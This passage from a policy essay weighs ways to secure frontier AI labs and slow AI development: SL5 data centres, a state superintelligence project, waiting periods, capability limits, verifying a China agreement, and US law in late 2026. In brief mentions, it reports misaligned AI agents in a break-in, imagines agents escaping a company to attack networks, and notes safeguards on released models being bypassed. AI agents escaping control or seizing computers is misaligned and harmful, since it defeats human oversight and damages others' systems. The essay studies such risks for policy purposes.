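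The letter is good evidence that concern about speed extends well beyond outside critics. It is weaker evidence that the signatories oppose their own managers, since Amodei himself called for a slowdown less than two months later. Officials also can't learn from it what is happening inside any particular company. An employee who reported a specific unreleased model or an ignored alarm would take a much greater personal risk than someone who signed a letter with a thousand colleagues.

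## State protection, slower development or agreement with China

The employees who signed the July letter asked the US government to help slow AI development. Others want the government to protect the companies while they continue development, or to negotiate limits with China. A country could try all three at once, but each depends on a different assumption: that companies can become secure while moving fast, that they would use the extra time well if they slowed down, or that each government can check whether the other is complying with an agreement.

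### Guarding the companies without slowing them

Feith proposes a security compact between the government and the frontier companies. Officials would pass on classified warnings, help companies vet their staff, investigate suspected spies and coordinate the response to a break-in. In return, the companies would meet "serious standards" for privileged access, monitoring, suppliers and incident response. Each side has information the other lacks, since an intelligence agency may know which foreign service is interested in a company, but only the company can see which employee opened a file. Feith names no security level and no penalty, so how much the compact would improve security depends on the terms the two sides agree.

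Sella Nevo's national plan to reach SL5, which the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) published, is much more specific. Over two to three years, the White House would coordinate the Pentagon, the NSA, the Commerce and Energy Departments and others. The NSA would help companies search their code for flaws. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended. The government would also share anti-tampering technology with chip makers, including technology it has so far kept to itself.

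Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the most important AI systems, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' logins. The companies would then have to repair the worst weaknesses quickly. Officials would learn far more from these exercises than from a review by people who cannot get into a company's systems.

The most expensive part would come in stages. Officials would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small prototypes that could run a finished model but not train a new one. A prototype could also protect a model in an emergency if the model's importance became clear only after training. Full-scale centres would follow. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. IFP expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars.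 A cost of $50 billion would equal about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing commitments alone.

IFP says the plan would not in itself slow AI, because it creates the option of SL5 without obliging anyone to use it. That is true only until a company moves its best model into the secure building, which would slow development. IFP leaves open whether the government would require this move, reward it or just hope companies make it. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest competitor will usually have a reason to delay.

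*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of these companies is a national responsibility, not a private business decision. It is addressed to the president, who can act sooner than Congress. But data centres take years to build, and a later president could undo an order before the work is finished.

Katzke and Futerman warn that even perfect protection against theft would not make the AI itself safe, and that China might become more alarmed once it could no longer see or copy American work.

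### A project run by the state

A stronger form of protection would have the government build superintelligence itself. Harris and Harris (2025), the founders of Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, former special forces operators and company researchers. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they argue that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company, and that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the companies are secure.

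They describe how a private race might end. An American company gets noticeably close to superintelligence. China sees this, steals what it needs, secretly sabotages the company's further work and gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish. Speed does not help in this scenario, because being ahead makes the company a target for theft.

Harris and Harris also report that company insiders claim foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models before 2024. If the insiders are right, the lack of any publicly confirmed theft is badly misleading. But they are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their claim. Harris and Harris accept that most companies have since improved their security somewhat.

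The project would need a new data centre with security designed in from the beginning, because security can't be added to a finished building or chip. The components would be hard to get, since China makes many of them and the United States would need years to replace that supply. The project would also work with American spies to disrupt similar projects abroad. This could be its most dangerous feature, because if the Chinese government caught the United States sabotaging its data centres, it would have firm evidence that the project was a threat to China.

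A single project would have one real advantage over today's companies, because it could pool the country's compute and stop for months of safety work without the risk of an American competitor passing it. Private companies can do this only if they all agree or the law requires it.

The main objection is that a state project would concentrate power. Harris and Harris concede that superintelligence would do so "in unprecedented ways" and that existing checks and balances were not designed for it. They propose safeguards like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use the system unchecked, and a way for ordinary Americans to eventually share its benefits. The nuclear comparison offers limited reassurance, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. A president could also use a superintelligence against courts or newspapers far more easily than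 a nuclear weapon, because it could help with surveillance, persuasion and policing every day.

Leaving superintelligence with companies concentrates power too, among unelected executives. But a government already commands the army and the police, and a state project would give it control of superintelligence as well, removing one of the few remaining divisions of power. The Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, which suggests how an administration might treat engineers who objected.

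### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safeguards can keep up. Amodei thought this made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, as badly misaligned as OpenAI's were, could take over computers across the whole internet.

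His September plan had three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult. In November, Amodei proposed that Congress write five principles into law, which Lifland quotes at length.

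- Companies would assess the risks, including security risks, whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
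- The government would control the overall pace, either by capping the compute that companies spend on AI research or by blocking powerful models that lack matching safeguards.

The government could also stop a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. As Johnson reports, Amodei prefers blocking unsafe models to capping compute because blocking gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards. Lifland prefers compute caps, which inspectors can check by counting chips. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle whether a particular model is safe enough, so officials deciding which models to block would face repeated disputes.

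The embedded evaluators may matter most for security because they could check defences that outside reviewers cannot see. Anthropic has already let in evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

### How much time the delays would buy

Lifland's median estimate is that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run may postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. On the day it promised the delay, Anthropic also promised that, for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. Lifland expects more from this second promise, which the company calls an experiment.

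Waiting periods work better because they slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. Each model becomes available later for building the next one, so the delays add up over several generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the total delay is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

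| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
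| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland) |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, so they are not independent. Lifland also generously assumes that, from January 2027, companies apply the longer wait to every small improvement.

All of the delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. At Gould and Bostock's figure of about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months, assuming the delay grew in proportion to the wait. Anthropic's 14 days are too short for that, but Amodei's law could in principle achieve it because an agency could extend the period substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver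 near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China. If Amodei is right, even a few months spent well would matter a great deal.

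### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI has proposed tying the slowdown to what models can do, an idea from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would adopt "common limits" on capability and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI's behaviour well enough.

Pachocki suggests basing the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. The model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the actual next token probability q, the loss on that token is −ln q. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that gave each correct token a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. If the average loss falls from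 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. An agreement might, for example, set a perplexity floor of 6.7 until companies could show that their monitoring worked on a model at that level.

The measure is a single number that companies already track, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their records of it. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Companies could game it, and a limit would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, whose gains it doesn't capture. He still offered to work on shared measures.

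A loss limit would also improve security only if the companies made security a condition for crossing it. For example, they could agree that nobody would train below a certain loss until outside testers had confirmed that security met SL4.

### China's gain and the incumbents' advantage

The usual objection to slowing down is that China would gain ground. Amodei thinks American companies usually lead by 6 to 12 months, so a four-month delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese companies continued at full speed. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills on chips for this purpose. Some Chinese progress also depends on distilling American models, so it would slow if American progress did.

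The deeper reply is that a lead is worth having only if the country can use it for safety or security. A company that is six months ahead but refuses to delay even one month for safety has no more time for safety work than a company that is level with its rival. If its model is poorly guarded, a thief can also erase the lead overnight by stealing it. This reply justifies a delay that is shorter than the lead and that companies use for safety or security. It does not justify an open-ended halt, or a delay that companies use to prepare a faster training run for the following month.

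Other critics ask who benefits from the rules. Axios reported in December that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf supports regulation but objects to letting the company that is winning decide how the race should be run.

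The charge is more justified for some rules than for others. Tests and audits cost a small company about as much as a large one. A $50 million bill would be 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter, but it could ruin a startup. Congress can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, and the original FRONTIER Act set heavier duties for bigger ones. A waiting period has the opposite effect, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and so holds back the leader while its competitors catch up.

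Anthropic has nevertheless given its critics grounds for criticism. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Six weeks later, Amodei called for the government to have the power to stop such releases. Anthropic's lobbying requests in 2027 will show which of the two positions it holds.

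### What an agreement with China could verify

A treaty against superintelligence would be hard to check because inspectors can't observe intentions and would have to look for things that a forbidden project needs. They could count advanced chips, compare the count with sales records, and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. With more access, they could check what share of its chips a company uses for AI research, or read the logs that show when it first used a new model to work on the next one. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

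The conflict that Coe and Vaynman found between inspection and secrecy would be severe in an AI agreement with China. A Chinese inspector with an employee's access to OpenAI would be very valuable to Chinese intelligence, and SL5 security would not allow that inspector into the building. Chip counts and power readings reveal far less, so the first agreements would probably have to rely on them. China would also have little reason to trust METR, an American organisation, to report on American companies.

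Inspections can be useful even when they miss many hidden projects. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is holding back, and inspectors would find a hidden project 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the estimate rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), or 62.5 per cent. In the trust dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a government should hold back once it puts the chance that its rival is holding back at 50 per cent or more, so this inspection would change its decision from racing to holding back. If inspectors would find only 20 per cent of hidden projects, the estimate would rise to 45 per cent, and the government should still race.

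A slowdown can also work with weaker inspections than a halt would need. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both countries stop. If China secretly kept working at full speed, it would catch up in six months. If both had instead agreed to work at half speed, China would gain only half a month for every month of cheating and would need a year to catch up, so inspectors would have twice as long to notice.

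Chip counts become less useful over time, however. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of a country's chips, a hidden project has at most the remaining tenth. But if better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, then after about 27 months that tenth could do what the country's entire stock can do today. An agreement would also have to slow research into such methods, or account for a growing share of the chips.

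An agreement would also need terms that the weaker side could accept. Amodei wants coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". China would then have to promise not to catch up while remaining short of chips. American negotiators could offer access to safety research or finished AI services, but China may not consider that enough.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

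The two governments have taken one small practical step. In September 2026, when Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded this. A hotline requires no inspections. If AI agents escaped from an American company and began attacking Chinese networks, officials could use it to explain that the attack was accidental and not an act of war.

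Neither side has presented this as an agreement to slow down. Trump insisted the same month that the United States would stay ahead. *Qiushi* has warned of an intelligence explosion, while Xi has called for countries to share AI more openly. These statements suggest that Chinese leaders might discuss the danger, but sharing AI more openly would spread powerful models to the developers a treaty would need to restrain.

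Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, as soon as possible, to gain time and convince Beijing that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. A pause would send a much clearer signal than a speech. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. But the first American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons took two and a half years, several times longer than the present American lead, so the United States would have to judge within months whether the negotiations were making progress.

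### What binds the companies in December 2026

The accord that the companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary. It calls for four layers of control, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the accord covers protection against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

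The White House has since given companies until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported. Auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. Nobody has announced a penalty for a company that misses either deadline.

The administration can evidently also stop a model's release. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says the government caused two models, evidently the same ones, to be unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month. By October a federal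 framework was working as an unofficial licensing system for new models, although Trump's June order had ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House had not published the framework, so companies and voters could not read the rules officials were using, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not establish which models it covered.

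State law is public and binding but requires little. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier companies to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection. Companies must report a theft of weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so they would not have to report a quiet theft by an intelligence agency this way. The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, far less than serious security costs. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027.

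In a September letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Congress has moved in that direction. A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, three serious bills were pending, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

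| Bill | Who would test models | What companies would have to meet | Control over pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | None directly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | Limits on the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to AI development |

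The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposals, and its limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Officials could issue emergency orders to halt development almost as soon as the bill passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, the year by which OpenAI expects to have automated researchers.

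Hashim and colleagues mention no required level of weight security in any of the three bills. The revised FRONTIER Act could hardly impose one without binding standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, the regulator could perhaps write SL3 or SL4 into its safety standards if it counted theft as a safety risk. A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act of September, would also make some requirements compulsory, according to Mills. None of these bills is law. Under the published rules, a frontier company in December 2026 can choose how well to protect its weights, as long as it describes its practices truthfully in California and keeps to them.
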